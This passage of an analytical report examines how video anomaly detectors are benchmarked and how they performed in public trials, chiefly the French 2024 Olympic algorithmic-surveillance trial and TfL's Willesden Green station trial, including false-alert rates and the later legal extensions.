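If the 1.9 per cent figure refers to frames, the software would be wrong for about 27 minutes a day, and the number of alerts would depend on how those frames were grouped. The figure is least likely to refer to whole videos, because the test set has 150 normal videos, of which two would be 1.3 per cent and three would be 2.0 per cent. It could refer to segments, since 91 out of 4,800 is 1.9 per cent. In that case, a garage with 50 cameras could get nearly 11,000 false alerts a day, before any merging of repeats.

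*Weakly-Supervised Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Video* (2021) seems to have used a different unit. It tested the 2018 method on a version of UCF-Crime without the explosions and reported a false-alarm rate of 4.00 per cent for that method and 2.00 per cent for its own. These rates match six and three of the 150 normal videos, which would mean at least 15 and 7 false alerts per camera per day, and more if some videos contained several. Because three videos is a very small count, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the newer method's true rate runs from about 0.4 to 5.7 per cent. The apparently better method could therefore produce from one or two to about 21 alerts a day.

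The detector in the 2018 paper failed on two videos for different reasons. In a night video it made perception errors, raising false alarms when insects flew in front of the camera and, because the scene was too dark, missing a burglar climbing through an office window. In the other, it treated a crowd as an anomaly when people suddenly gathered to watch a relay race in the street. Anyone who recognised a race would have expected spectators. The detector also worked on frames reduced to 320 by 240 pixels, so a key fob in the garage example would be smaller than a single pixel.

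All of these scores date from 2018 to 2021, so they show how the method performed then but not how well detectors work in 2026.

### When a bicycle counts as an anomaly

Earlier test collections contain even less that would interest a security guard. The two UCSD sets, Ped1 and Ped2, have 70 and 28 short videos, each set filmed at a single location. According to *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, their anomalies include cyclists, skaters, small carts and wheelchairs on a walkway. Another set, Avenue, includes people throwing paper.

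These labels are reasonable for testing whether software can detect a departure from its training footage. But the test credits a detector for flagging a wheelchair user, an alert a guard would have no use for. A detector could therefore score perfectly and still send a control room only irrelevant alerts. The test also doesn't measure how the detector would treat a cyclist where cycling is normal.

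ShanghaiTech covers more places. *MIST* (2021) describes it as 437 videos from a campus, with 13 scenes and 130 abnormal events. The dataset was made for detectors that learn only from normal footage, so all the abnormal videos were originally in the test set. Other researchers later moved some of them into the training set so that detectors could learn from abnormal footage too. *A Lightweight Video Anomaly Detection Model with Weak Supervision* (2023) uses this new split and explains that it puts all 13 scenes in both the training and test sets.

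### Moving to a new camera

A high score on the rearranged ShanghaiTech set indicates that a detector works well on scenes that were in its training footage, but it is little evidence of how the detector will perform in a garage where the owner has just installed it. The garage's cameras may hang from a low ceiling, with pillars in the way, headlights shining into the lens and wet floors reflecting the cars. A detector that has learned what a campus path looks like could treat any of these as unusual.

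To test for this problem, researchers can keep all the footage from some cameras out of training. The relabelled part of MEVA allows such a test on a small scale, since 3 of its 12 test cameras did not appear in the training videos. Researchers then need to report the results for new and familiar cameras separately. If software raised 5 false alerts a day on each of the 9 familiar cameras and 50 on each of the 3 new ones, the average would be about 16, which is far from the actual rate for either group.

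UCF-Crime mixes videos from many sites, so its test set probably contains many views that are absent from training. This makes it a better guide than UCSD to how software will perform on new cameras. But tests on internet videos from many places can't measure how often one garage's lights, pillars and regular visitors would set off the software over a month.

*Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* notes that some older methods learned what was normal from the first part of a video and produced many false alarms when conditions in front of the same camera changed, for example at a different time of day. A garage full of commuters at eight in the morning and nearly empty at midnight would be difficult for such a method. Training on several weeks of footage would help, but the owner would have to put up with the false alarms in the meantime or leave the system off.

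### How a good ROC score can hide too many alerts

The main result in many of these papers is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, usually calculated frame by frame. The 2018 detector's AUC on UCF-Crime was 75.41 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

The area under the ROC curve covers every possible threshold, including many that no control room could use. In discussing its curve, the 2018 paper calls false-positive rates of 0.1 to 0.3 low. For a camera that runs 24 hours a day, those rates mean about 2.4 to 7.2 hours of false detections daily.

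A hypothetical detector with an AUC of 95 per cent can still be a poor choice for a garage. Suppose it scores footage in ten-second windows, or 8,640 per camera per day, and that the scores of harmless windows and of real events each follow a bell curve of the same width. It would then perform as follows.

| False-positive rate | False alerts per camera per day | Real events detected |
|---|---|---|
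| 10% | 864 | 85% |
| 1% | 86 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 22% |
| 0.012% | 1 | 9% |

With 50 cameras, the software would still produce 50 false alerts a day at the last setting and would miss about nine in ten real events. The AUC is the same in every row.

The discrepancy would be worse if 1 per cent of harmless windows scored higher than every real event and the rest scored lower. The AUC would be 99 per cent, but the software could not detect any event without also raising about 86 false alerts per camera per day. The high-scoring harmless windows might all show the same thing, such as drivers trying to open the wrong car.

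A low false-alarm rate can be just as misleading without the detection rate. In the 2018 tests, a simple classifier gave very low scores to almost all videos, including anomalous ones. It would have raised few false alarms at a high threshold, but its AUC was 50 per cent, no better than guessing. *Detection of Object Throwing Behavior in Surveillance Videos* (2024) reports that a change in training reduced the false-alarm rate on normal videos, to zero in the early stages. To judge that improvement, a garage owner would also need to know how many throws the detector caught at the same threshold.

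Counting by frame also distorts the score by giving long events more weight. At 30 frames per second, a two-minute fight lasts 3,600 frames, while a three-second theft of a bag from an open car lasts 90. A detector that recognises the fight but misses the theft loses very little of its score, although the garage owner may be far more worried about thefts.

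## Unattended luggage: results from French stations

SNCF sets up a security perimeter around an average of 14,000 abandoned objects a year, according to the Comité d'évaluation. SNCF staff have 20 minutes to investigate an object after it is found, and if they find the owner in that time, they can avoid the perimeter and the train delays that follow. On RATP's lines, the number of abandoned objects rose by 263 per cent between 2019 and 2023. Both companies therefore wanted software that would detect a bag while its owner was probably still in the station.

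A 2024 trial counted alerts over several weeks in working French stations, unlike the tests on recorded video. Most of the alerts for abandoned objects were false, and most of the correct ones were irrelevant.

### From a still object to an alert

Researchers have worked on this problem for two decades. In 2006, PETS, a workshop on evaluating tracking and surveillance software, made it the subject of a public challenge. Smith, Quelhas and Gatica-Perez (2006), in *Detecting Abandoned Luggage Items in a Public Space*, describe the footage as seven left-luggage scenarios of increasing complexity. Entrants had to write software that set off an alarm when it determined that an owner had abandoned their luggage.

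Under the PETS rule, a bag counts as abandoned when its owner has been more than *a* metres away for more than *b* seconds, with both numbers fixed in advance. If d(s) is the distance between the bag and its owner at moment s, the software should raise an alarm at moment t when:

d(s) > a for every s from t − b to t

In this condition, d is the distance to the owner rather than to the nearest person, so the software has to identify the owner before it can measure d.

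The software first looks for something that stands still and is not part of the background. One method is to average all the frames from the last minute or two. At 25 frames per second, a one-minute average combines 1,500 frames. A passer-by who covers one spot for a second is in only 25 of them and almost vanishes from the average, while a suitcase that stands there for the full minute is in all 1,500. The software then compares the average with a stored picture of the background, and the suitcase shows up as a difference. A new bench, a puddle or a person asleep on the floor would show up in the same way. Averaging over a longer period removes slow walkers more thoroughly but delays the alert.

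Most of the early systems used size to decide which of these differences was a bag. They treated any still object below a certain size as luggage, so they could mistake a person sitting on the floor for a bag.

The next step is to link the bag to a person. Several systems labelled the nearest tracked person as the owner when the bag first appeared. Others looked for the moment when one moving shape, a traveller carrying a bag, split into two. Both methods can pick the wrong person. If two friends stop together and one puts down a rucksack, the other may be standing closer to it. In a dense crowd, several people and their bags may form a single shape, so there is no clear split.

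The software must then follow the owner, and nobody else, for at least *b* seconds. If the tracker loses the owner behind a pillar, the software may raise an alert even though the owner is standing two metres from the bag.

The PETS organisers kept their scenarios simple, mainly to test whether the basic image processing could cope with real settings. The British Home Office also included abandoned baggage in i-LIDS, a collection of surveillance video for testing products against government requirements. Products had to report every defined event with as few false alarms as possible. Beleznai, Gemeiner and Zinner (2013), in *Reliable Left Luggage Detection Using Stereo Depth and Intensity Cues*, still called the reliable and timely detection of abandoned items in public places unsolved, and listed difficulties such as shadows, changes in lighting, clutter and objects that block the view.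 They proposed measuring depth with a pair of cameras, which should help to tell a suitcase from a shadow because a shadow is flat.

The French report gives the example of a rule that triggers an alert when nobody has been beside a suitcase for a minute. The rule uses the distance to the nearest person instead of the distance to the owner, so the software no longer has to work out whose bag it is. But it can now make two other mistakes. It raises a false alert if it fails to detect an owner standing beside the bag, and it raises no alert if the owner has left and a stranger is standing there.

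### The trial and its legal limits

Article 10 of France's law of 19 May 2023 for the Olympic and Paralympic Games permitted the trial until 31 March 2025. It allowed police forces, fire services and the security departments of SNCF and RATP to use software on live surveillance video, but only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. A decree listed eight types of incident that the software could report, including abandoned objects.

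The law banned facial recognition, other biometric techniques and any linking with other personal data files. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about an individual. The Comité d'évaluation points out that an operator could therefore use the software to detect abandoned luggage but not to find its owner.

The interior ministry bought the software centrally. Bidders' products had to detect intrusions, crowd movements and excessive crowd density, but detecting abandoned objects was optional. France's national testing laboratory tried five competing products on footage the ministry had produced for the purpose. Wintics won the contracts for the Paris region and for public transport, so SNCF, RATP and the Paris police all used its software. Cannes, the only town to take part, used a product from Videtics. The station results therefore come from one company's software as it was in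 2024.

Operational use began on 19 April 2024 with a concert near Paris. By the end of December, the four operators had used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The Paris police did not use it to detect abandoned objects because they expected little benefit from doing so in the street.

The committee had an independent chair, and its members included parliamentarians, data-protection specialists and representatives of the services that used the software. Members visited control rooms before, during and after the Games. The figures are independent of the software's supplier but not of its customers, because the operators provided the counts and decided which alerts were correct.

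SNCF used the existing fixed cameras in its stations around Paris. At the Olympics it ran 420 analyses on 316 cameras, each covering one type of incident on one video feed, and 161 of them were for abandoned objects. It avoided cameras with an optical zoom because staff draw the detection zone on a fixed view, and the zone no longer fits when the camera moves. SNCF spent nearly two weeks adjusting the settings for the early events, and RATP spent ten days on this before the Olympics. RATP then analysed up to 300 feeds at a time and changed its selection of cameras every two or three days, using 830 in all.

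### Two thirds false, and few that mattered

The table gives the operators' counts for abandoned objects, as reported by the Comité d'évaluation. The RATP totals and the number of false alerts for all SNCF events combined are calculated from the other figures.

| | SNCF, Olympics | SNCF, all events | RATP, Olympics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 270 | 629 | 193 |
| Correct | 102 | 206 | 42 |
| False | 168 | 423 | 151 |
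| False-alert share | 62% | 67% | 78% |

SNCF's total covers 56 days and six events, including the Olympics. Outside the Olympics, 255 of its 359 alerts (71 per cent) were false. RATP had similar results at the Paralympics. In Cannes, the Videtics software produced many false alerts for objects and no convincing ones during the film festival in May 2024.

Of SNCF's 168 false alerts during the Olympics, 94 were for station furniture and 35 were for reflections, puddles or light. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning or maintenance equipment. SNCF considered the other 21 relevant, or about one in 13 of all 270 alerts.

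RATP counted only 2 of 193 alerts as relevant, but its software may not have been that much worse than SNCF's, because the two companies seem to have defined relevance differently. SNCF judged relevance by the kind of object. At RATP, the relevant alerts of all types during the Olympics total 14, the same number that its reviewers passed on to the security control room, so RATP appears to have counted an alert as relevant only if somebody passed it on. RATP attributed the low number to the many staff already in its stations, who could deal with a situation before the control room had to.

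Most of the alerts were false, but they were few. SNCF received about 11 object alerts a day across all its events, and RATP received about 10 a day during the Olympics. SNCF added no staff to handle the alerts.

SNCF has about 11,000 cameras in its Paris-region stations. If all of them had produced object alerts at the Olympic rate of 270 for 161 feeds, SNCF would have received about 18,000 during the Games, more than 11,000 of them false. This projection is rough, since SNCF chose the cameras for the trial and others may have better or worse views.

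The counts also don't show how many different objects caused the alerts. The Comité d'évaluation warns that one object can set off the software repeatedly, for example station equipment that it mistakes for luggage. The 94 furniture alerts could therefore have come from 94 benches and signs, or from a handful on a few badly adjusted cameras, in which case a few changes to the settings would have removed most of them. SNCF's operators wanted to be able to switch off the analysis on a camera that kept producing false alerts, but they could do so only when a representative of the interior ministry was present.

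### What the software got wrong

The committee's list of errors includes examples of all three causes of bad alerts: perception errors, missing common sense and missing information.

Many of the false positives were perception errors. The software sometimes failed to detect owners who were sitting down, whose clothes were close in colour to the floor or the wall, or whose legs were hidden behind their luggage. A person looking at the same picture would usually find the owner, partly by using common sense to infer that a head above a pile of suitcases must belong to somebody standing behind them.

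The software also misclassified puddles, reflections and shadows as objects. Heavy rain at the start of the Olympics made this worse, because operators had adjusted their settings in fine weather. SNCF blamed puddles for some of the false alerts at the Gare du Nord. A depth measurement like the one Beleznai and colleagues proposed might have prevented some of these errors, but probably not the confusion with benches, since they are solid objects too.

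The software also mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for objects. This is probably because somebody who spends hours on a station floor beside a few bags stays still for much longer than a traveller. The Comité d'évaluation considers this error more serious than the other confusions. It found no discriminatory use of the software, but warned that the error could lead to the targeting of homeless people if somebody used the system for purposes that the law did not allow.

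The alerts for benches, signs, bins, buckets and cleaning machines were mainly due to missing common sense. Anyone who recognises a bench knows that nobody left it behind. In some of the furniture alerts, the software may have mistaken part of a bench for a bag. In others, it may have correctly detected a solid object standing alone but lacked the knowledge that such objects always stand alone. SNCF did not count these two causes separately. It classed furniture alerts as false and cleaning-equipment alerts as correct but irrelevant, although much the same knowledge would have prevented both kinds of alert.

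Some of this knowledge is local and changes quickly. SNCF had put extra furniture in the Gare du Nord for the Games, and the software reported it as abandoned. A member of staff would have needed to see it only once to know that it belonged there.

More training would probably help. The committee sees a case for training the software specifically on SNCF's equipment, and RATP also wants algorithms trained on its own network. This was difficult during the trial because the law did not allow the suppliers to collect training footage from the cameras. The suppliers improved their training after operators reported errors, but there was time to install only some of the updates before the Olympics.

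SNCF's figures allow an estimate of how much such training could achieve. If the software had ignored all station furniture without losing any real detections, it would have produced 176 alerts at the Olympics instead of 270, and 58 per cent would have been correct. If it had also ignored cleaning and maintenance equipment, 95 alerts would have remained, 21 of them relevant. If it had ignored reflections, puddles and light as well, there would have been 60 alerts, and about one in three would have been relevant, compared with one in 13 of the original 270.

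The assumption that no real detections would be lost is optimistic. Travellers often put their bags down next to benches, so software that ignores the area around a bench will miss some bags. Someone could also hide something dangerous in a cleaner's bucket. The software would have to recognise the bench and still detect the rucksack under it.

The last cause is missing information, which occurs when the owner is outside the picture. The software processed each camera's view separately, so it raised an alert, and SNCF's operators then had to look for the owner on neighbouring cameras.

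### Telling the owner from a stranger

The ownership problem causes missed bags as well as false alerts. If a traveller leaves a bag and somebody else stops beside it, the software treats the bag as attended. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the software mostly detected personal luggage correctly when the area around it was completely empty, which is unusual in a busy station or outside a stadium. The table does not include missed bags because the operators only counted alerts.

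For example, a man leaves a suitcase on a crowded concourse. Over the next ten minutes, 12 strangers in turn stand next to it for 50 seconds each to read the departure board. Under a rule that requires a minute with nobody beside the suitcase, it never counts as unattended during that time. Under the PETS rule, the strangers would make no difference, because only the man's distance from the suitcase counts.

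The committee explains that the software could not distinguish between the people who had been near an object because it could not identify them. This explanation is incomplete, because software can follow the PETS rule without a name or a face. It can assign the man an arbitrary number when he puts the suitcase down and track him under that number as he walks away. This may work well in an empty corridor. On a crowded concourse, however, people constantly block the camera's view of one another, and each time the software loses the man it has to determine whether the next person it detects is him, which requires comparing people's appearance in some way.

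Software can compare people without biometrics by using the colour of their clothes and their general shape. SNCF and RATP took part in Prevent, a European programme that aimed to do this and ran from September 2021 to August 2024 with a budget of €13.3 million. Its software was supposed to detect an abandoned object, link it to its owner by similarity of appearance and then locate the owner. The French law of 2023 made no provision for such searches, and the trial could use only products chosen through the national tender. SNCF and RATP therefore cancelled the operational tests they had planned for 2024, but prototypes ran in the metros of Lisbon, Genoa and Barcelona.

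Searching by appearance would narrow down the possible owners but often not identify the right one. If 500 people are in a station and one in 20 has a similar build and dark coat, 25 people match the description. Knowing when and in which direction the owner left would rule out some of them. A wrong match could still send staff after a stranger, or lead the software to treat a bag as attended because somebody in a similar coat was standing next to it.

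The committee asks whether a future law should allow this kind of search while keeping the ban on biometric identification, but it leaves the answer to politicians. The argument for allowing it is that it addresses the error that better object recognition cannot fix, and could help return a suitcase to its owner before anyone closes a platform. Against this, software that can find a bag's owner from a description could find anyone else the same way. Staff requests were not limited to the owners of lost luggage. RATP staff asked to be able to follow individuals without biometrics, and SNCF's video operators asked for an automatic search for people in real time.

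### An alert as a reason to look

Opinions were more mixed about the detection of abandoned objects than about the software in general. One of SNCF's video operators told the Comité d'évaluation in April 2024 that the false alerts did not bother him, because he could always see what had caused them. SNCF argues that the number of genuine errors looks worse than it is. The committee saw no harm in an alert that leads an operator to check a suitcase whose owner is just out of frame.

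At least 129 of SNCF's 168 false alerts at the Olympics were for furniture, reflections, puddles or light, so at most 39 were for bags whose owners were out of frame. The argument that counting false alerts as plain errors makes the software look less useful than it is applies best to these bags, because a suitcase that might be abandoned could matter, whereas a bench or a puddle does not. Even if all 39 alerts had been useful, only 60 of the 270 alerts in total would have been worth a look.

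RATP argues that the sooner its staff learn of an object, the sooner they can check it and perhaps find the owner, without a security perimeter or an explosives-detection dog. It calls the software's contribution extremely valuable but accepts that the algorithms need more training. Early alerts could plausibly help in this way, but RATP's two relevant object alerts at the Olympics are very little evidence that they often did.

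SNCF reports seven interventions following its alerts during the trial, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. In that case, the software flagged an object at the Gare du Nord during the Paralympics, and staff set up a security perimeter and brought in a dog team. RATP also mentions interventions for abandoned objects but does not count them separately. A perimeter is a precaution, so the Gare du Nord case does not show that the object was dangerous or that staff would have missed it without the software.

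SNCF expects the software to lead to many more interventions in normal times, because stations had unusually many security staff during the Games, and they could find objects themselves. This is plausible, since staff set up about 38 perimeters a day over a normal year. To test this expectation, SNCF would need to record, for each abandoned object, whether the software or a person found it first and how many minutes the alert saved.

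## Other alerts in public trials: intrusion, crowds, falls, fare evasion and aggression

If missing common sense causes many bad alerts, software should do better with events that depend on position than with events that depend on meaning. It should be better at detecting a person on a railway track, which depends almost entirely on where they are, than an abandoned bag, which depends on who owns it and whether that person is coming back. The other alerts in the French trial, and those in a year-long trial at a London Underground station, roughly test this idea. It holds only in part, because some events with a simple meaning, such as a fire, were hard to recognise.

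### Intrusion and crowd density

The table shows what the French operators reported to the Comité d'évaluation. The percentages and the alert totals for RATP and SNCF are calculated from the reported counts.

| Alert | Operator and period | Alerts | False | False-alert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% |
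| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| Intrusion | SNCF, all events | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% |

For abandoned objects, 78 per cent of alerts were false at RATP and 67 per cent at SNCF. Within each company, the same supplier's software produced both kinds of alert during the same events, so the gap probably comes from what the software was trying to detect rather than from the product. But the cameras may have differed, since each company chose which feeds to analyse for each kind of alert.

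The committee states that more than 80 per cent of SNCF's 989 alerts at the Olympics were correct, but its other counts put the share at 78 per cent at most. SNCF had 660 correct intrusion alerts over all its events. Even if all of them came from the Olympics, adding the 102 correct object alerts and five correct crowd-density alerts would give only 767.

Cautious settings account for some of the good results on density. Operators chose high thresholds to avoid disturbing their staff, and at the Cannes film festival the software raised no density alerts. Nobody counted the dense crowds that it missed. SNCF reported 100 per cent precision for density at the Olympics, but this was based on only five alerts. At the 95 per cent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true precision as low as 48 per cent.

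Few of the correct alerts mattered. RATP considered 11 of its 1,222 correct intrusion alerts relevant, and one of its 305 correct density alerts. Its reviewers had to check about 140 intrusion alerts, true and false, for each relevant one. SNCF intervened six times after intrusion alerts, or once for every 149 alerts. The Paris police reported a higher rate at the Paralympics, where the command room acted on 55 of 431 alerts of all types. But the committee credits the software with only one police intervention that would not have happened without it, so most of those actions were probably minor.

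An alert based on position can easily be correct but irrelevant, because many people have good reasons to be in a restricted area. At the Cannes festival, everyone the software detected entering a restricted area was a security guard. Committee members who visited an Olympic site saw that a single step in the wrong direction could set off a wrong-way alert. Density alerts were redundant because crowds form at exits and ticket machines, where staff are usually present and can see them.

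RATP's reviewers received only about 77 intrusion alerts a day during the Olympics, and a few alerts in the trial had serious consequences. At SNCF, one alert led a video operator to a person in a tunnel closed to the public, and a security team then fined them. Another showed somebody on the tracks in the Eurostar area of the Gare du Nord, and the police arrested them further along. According to the committee, RATP halved the time it took to intervene after an alert. These cases are better evidence that the alerts were useful than anything the trial produced for abandoned objects.

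### Why a person on the platform appears on the track

Even software that only has to locate a person can get the location wrong. A camera image is flat, so the head and chest of someone standing on a platform may overlap the part of the image that shows the track. If staff have marked that part as a forbidden zone, the software reports an intrusion.

The size of the error follows from similar triangles. Suppose a camera hangs at height H and a person of height h stands x metres away from the point below it. In the picture, the top of the person's head covers a point on the floor at this distance:

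x × H ÷ (H − h)

RATP's cameras hang no more than about 2.6 metres above the platform and 2.7 to 3 metres from its edge. If a camera 2.6 metres up and 2.9 metres from the edge faces the track, a person 1.7 metres tall standing 1.5 metres in front of it is still 1.4 metres from the edge, but in the picture their head covers a point 1.4 metres beyond it. A higher camera would reduce this error but would also make people smaller in the picture.

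The software could avoid the mistake by using only the position of the feet when they are visible, but in a crowd they often aren't. The committee recommends drawing the zones more tightly around the dangerous intrusions. This takes some judgement, because a person sitting on the edge of the platform appears both on the platform and over the track, and is in danger without having left the platform.

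Trains caused a similar problem. At first, SNCF had difficulty separating the outline of a train from the zone around it, so the software reported passengers who were getting on and off. A person over the rails is in danger when the track is empty but not when they are standing in a carriage, so even a rule about position had to take into account whether a train was there.

Other position errors were unrelated to context. At Vaires-sur-Marne, animals, insects and branches moving in the wind set off many intrusion alerts. During a marathon at Cannes, the wrong-way detector's directions were reversed, and the supplier did not manage to correct this before the race ended.

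Darkness is a more serious limitation. SNCF and RATP see most track intrusions at night, when an alert would be most useful, but the software performed much worse without good lighting. It worked best in enclosed spaces such as station corridors.

### Crowd movements, fires and falls

A crowd movement is harder to define than a crowd. The software has to distinguish people who are fleeing or rushing together from people who happen to be walking the same way. It sometimes reported unhurried groups moving in one direction, as happens whenever a train empties. RATP therefore set the speed for an alert so high that it received none during the Olympics, though it had received one earlier, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF and the Paris police each recorded two movements. We can tell very little from so few cases about how well the software would detect a panic.

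The committee judged fire detection very unsatisfactory, even though fire should be easier, since flames are dangerous in most public places whoever lit them. The two products that the Paris police and Cannes tested mistook car lights, emergency beacons, illuminated shop signs and reflections in the street for fire, as well as fountains at sunrise and sunset. These are perception errors, but common sense would also help to prevent them. A person who sees an orange glow in a fountain recognises the fountain and looks for the sun.

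When the Paris police tried the fall detector while adjusting the settings, it confused people with any object of similar size in the street. It produced so many false positives that the police did not use it during the events. In Cannes, the software mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. Better perception would remove such mistakes, but the software would still have to distinguish somebody who has fallen from somebody who has sat or lain down deliberately.

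A sequence of frames can help distinguish a fall from sitting down. A person who falls usually goes from upright to horizontal in about a second, while a person who sits down moves more slowly and ends up in a different posture. But in a crowd the software may lose sight of the person during the movement. Wintics, the company that supplied the Paris police, acknowledged the limits of its fall detection and pointed out that they were known when the contract was awarded. The interior ministry thought it useful to test the function anyway.

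### Guns at Cannes

Only Cannes tested gun detection. Wintics had decided not to develop the function because it did not consider its software good enough, so the results are for Videtics' software. At the film festival in May 2024, an outstretched arm or a person scratching their nose could set off a gun alert. The software also missed some of the guns police officers were carrying, particularly those held close to the body.

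Results improved later in the year. At the Christmas market, the software detected patrolling soldiers' weapons and children's toy pistols. It also flagged an unsharpened katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall, and municipal police went to check it. The committee counts the katana as a sign of progress, but the alert would have been wrong if the software was supposed to report only firearms. The soldiers' weapons were real but irrelevant, because the soldiers were there to protect the market.

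The committee attributes the improvement mainly to lower cameras, better settings and smoother cooperation with the supplier. The Christmas market, unlike the marathon, also lasted long enough for staff to refine the settings. The software did not learn from experience during the trial, so most of the gain came from people using it better.

Cannes also raised the alert threshold after the festival produced far more alerts than its officers could handle. This alone would have reduced false alerts, but it may also have made the system miss more guns. The committee gives no counts of correct and false gun alerts for either period, so the improvement is hard to measure. Bag straps and pushchairs were still causing a significant number of false positives at the end. Even a perfect detector would help only if the gun were visible and officers arrived very quickly.

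### A year at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tested a wider range of alerts at Willesden Green station in north-west London from October 2022 to September 2023. According to *Smart Stations*, TfL's end-of-trial review, the project began with 77 possible use cases and settled on 11. Each covered one or more kinds of detection, from people on the track to wet floors. The software analysed video from analogue cameras that were about 20 years old.

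Supervisors could rate an alert "Invalid", "Valid (No Action Required)" or "Valid (Action Required)". These ratings correspond to false positives, irrelevant alerts and useful ones. The review breaks down the alerts by type but not by rating, so readers can't calculate error rates from it, and its claims of high accuracy are difficult to check.

The system generated over 44,000 alerts. It sent over 19,000 to supervisors and acknowledged 25,000 automatically, so the 19,000 is not a count of false alerts. The counts for individual alert types also include simulations that staff ran to train and test the software. Weapon detection, for instance, produced six alerts, although TfL had no reported weapon incidents. These alerts probably came from tests in which a police firearms officer walked around the closed station with a handgun and a machete.

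Some alerts were accurate but not useful. The litter detector correctly found newspapers and paper cups that passengers had left behind, but staff already had a regular cleaning schedule and the alerts annoyed them, so TfL switched the detector off. TfL also stopped monitoring one of the gates at the end of a platform, because the driver walked through it whenever a train terminated at the station, and the software correctly detected the driver and raised an intruder alert. Night-shift supervisors asked TfL to turn off everything except the alert for people on the track while the station was closed, because they already knew who was working there.

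The bicycle and scooter alerts failed because the software could not distinguish e-scooters from children's scooters, or what TfL calls unfolded bikes from normal ones. After 644 alerts and several months of testing and complaints, TfL turned these detectors off as well.

### Stand-ins for fare evasion, aggression and distress

Fare evasion was the largest category, with over 26,000 alerts in 11 months. A camera cannot see whether somebody has paid, so the software looked for people who jumped over the gates, crawled under them, pushed them open or followed another passenger through. It soon flagged many adults with children, especially when children were travelling to and from school. The software had correctly detected two people passing through a gate together, but it lacked the everyday knowledge that a small child close behind an adult is probably with that adult and not evading the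 fare.

TfL marked these alerts as invalid and set the software to ignore tailgating by anyone shorter than the gate. The fix is sensible, but it uses height as a substitute for knowing who is travelling together. A tall child with a parent would still trigger an alert, while a short adult who followed a stranger through might not.

The rule became more important in the second half of the trial, when TfL unblurred the faces of suspected fare evaders to identify repeat offenders. A parent who takes a child through the same gate every school day would look like a repeat offender if the software wrongly flagged each trip as fare evasion. However, staff had to recognise and report repeat offenders themselves, and they submitted too few reports for TfL to build a case against anyone.

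TfL originally wanted to detect aggressive acts but could not pursue this, partly because of the training data the model would have needed. It used raised arms as a cruder substitute, on the grounds that they commonly accompany aggression. But people also raise their arms to wave, stretch or put on a coat, and they can threaten or kick someone without raising them. The system produced 66 raised-arm alerts, including any from simulations, during a period in which TfL had no reports of workplace violence at the station, so none corresponded to a reported attack on staff.

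The gesture had a better use as a deliberate signal. TfL suggested that employees who felt threatened and could not reach their radio could raise their arms to alert the supervisor. The software would not have to infer anything from the movement, because staff would have agreed on its meaning. Passengers who wave would still set it off, but an employee in trouble would know how to trigger an alert.

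To help prevent suicide, the system reported anyone who sat on a bench for more than ten minutes or stood over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds. TfL based some of its time limits on behaviour before past suicide attempts. The bench rule produced 1,953 alerts and the yellow-line rule 2,194. Most people who sit on a bench for ten minutes are presumably just waiting, so the bench rule's precision in detecting suicidal people must be very low. But the usual response can be gentle. TfL noticed a huge increase in announcements asking passengers to step back from the yellow line, which is good advice for anyone standing over it.

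TfL's alert for falls covered any "person on floor", whatever the reason. It detected several passengers who had fallen and needed help, but also people sitting with their legs over the platform edge, rough sleepers and beggars. The French detectors had to distinguish falls from other reasons for being on the ground, whereas TfL considered all of these cases worth knowing about. Its broader definition removed a distinction that the software was likely to get wrong, but staff may receive an alert simply because a homeless person has sat down.

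### France extends the trial

The French trial was due to end in March 2025. Parliament first tried to extend it by amending a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council ruled in April 2025 that the amendment was unrelated to the bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology. Legislation for the 2030 Winter Olympics then extended the trial to the end of 2027. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, one speaker in the committee debate on that legislation argued that the time available before the 2024 Games had been too short and that it would be useful to continue.

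A second extension, part of the RIPOST law of 18 August 2026, a wide-ranging public order law, runs to the end of 2030. The Constitutional Council struck down several of the law's provisions, but algorithmic video is not among those listed in La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien*. The law also allows the software, previously allowed only around events, to operate at buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats. Başhoruz's *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (2026) reports that the transport minister named the Gare du Nord, the Saint-Charles station in Marseille and airports as possible sites. The interior ministry must set the official list, which lawyers were still waiting for in early October, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations*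 (2026).

Authorisations at these places can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) warns that this could make the surveillance almost permanent. Longer use could also produce better evidence of whether the software is useful, because staff would have more time to adjust the settings and the software would be tested in stations without the exceptional number of police and security staff present during the Games.

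Politicians were still arguing about the 2024 results when they debated the new law. In March 2026, the Paris police prefect conceded that the results had been mixed, according to Public Sénat's *« L'IA, j'y crois beaucoup »*. He argued that the software needed more data over time, for instance to recognise that vehicles travelling fast in a group might be taking part in an illegal street rodeo. This would be another judgement about meaning, since motorcyclists on an ordinary group ride can also travel fast.

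In May, a Socialist senator objected that the software did not work for crowd movements or weapons and was uneven for abandoned objects. The interior minister replied that it had proved itself in several uses and was indispensable. Neither cited counts from after 2024 in the exchange as Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* describes it, so the committee's figures were still the background to the decision. In September, La Quadrature du Net was asking whether the government would reappoint the committee for the new phase.

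## Whether vision-language models supply the missing common sense

SNCF had no way to tell its software that the extra furniture in the Gare du Nord belonged there. With a vision-language model, an operator could type this in a sentence. Such a model also already has general knowledge, so developers expect it to remove many false alarms. In tests from 2024 to 2026, the models recognised many harmless scenes as harmless, but most either raised a lot of false alarms or missed most of the real events.

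### What training on text adds

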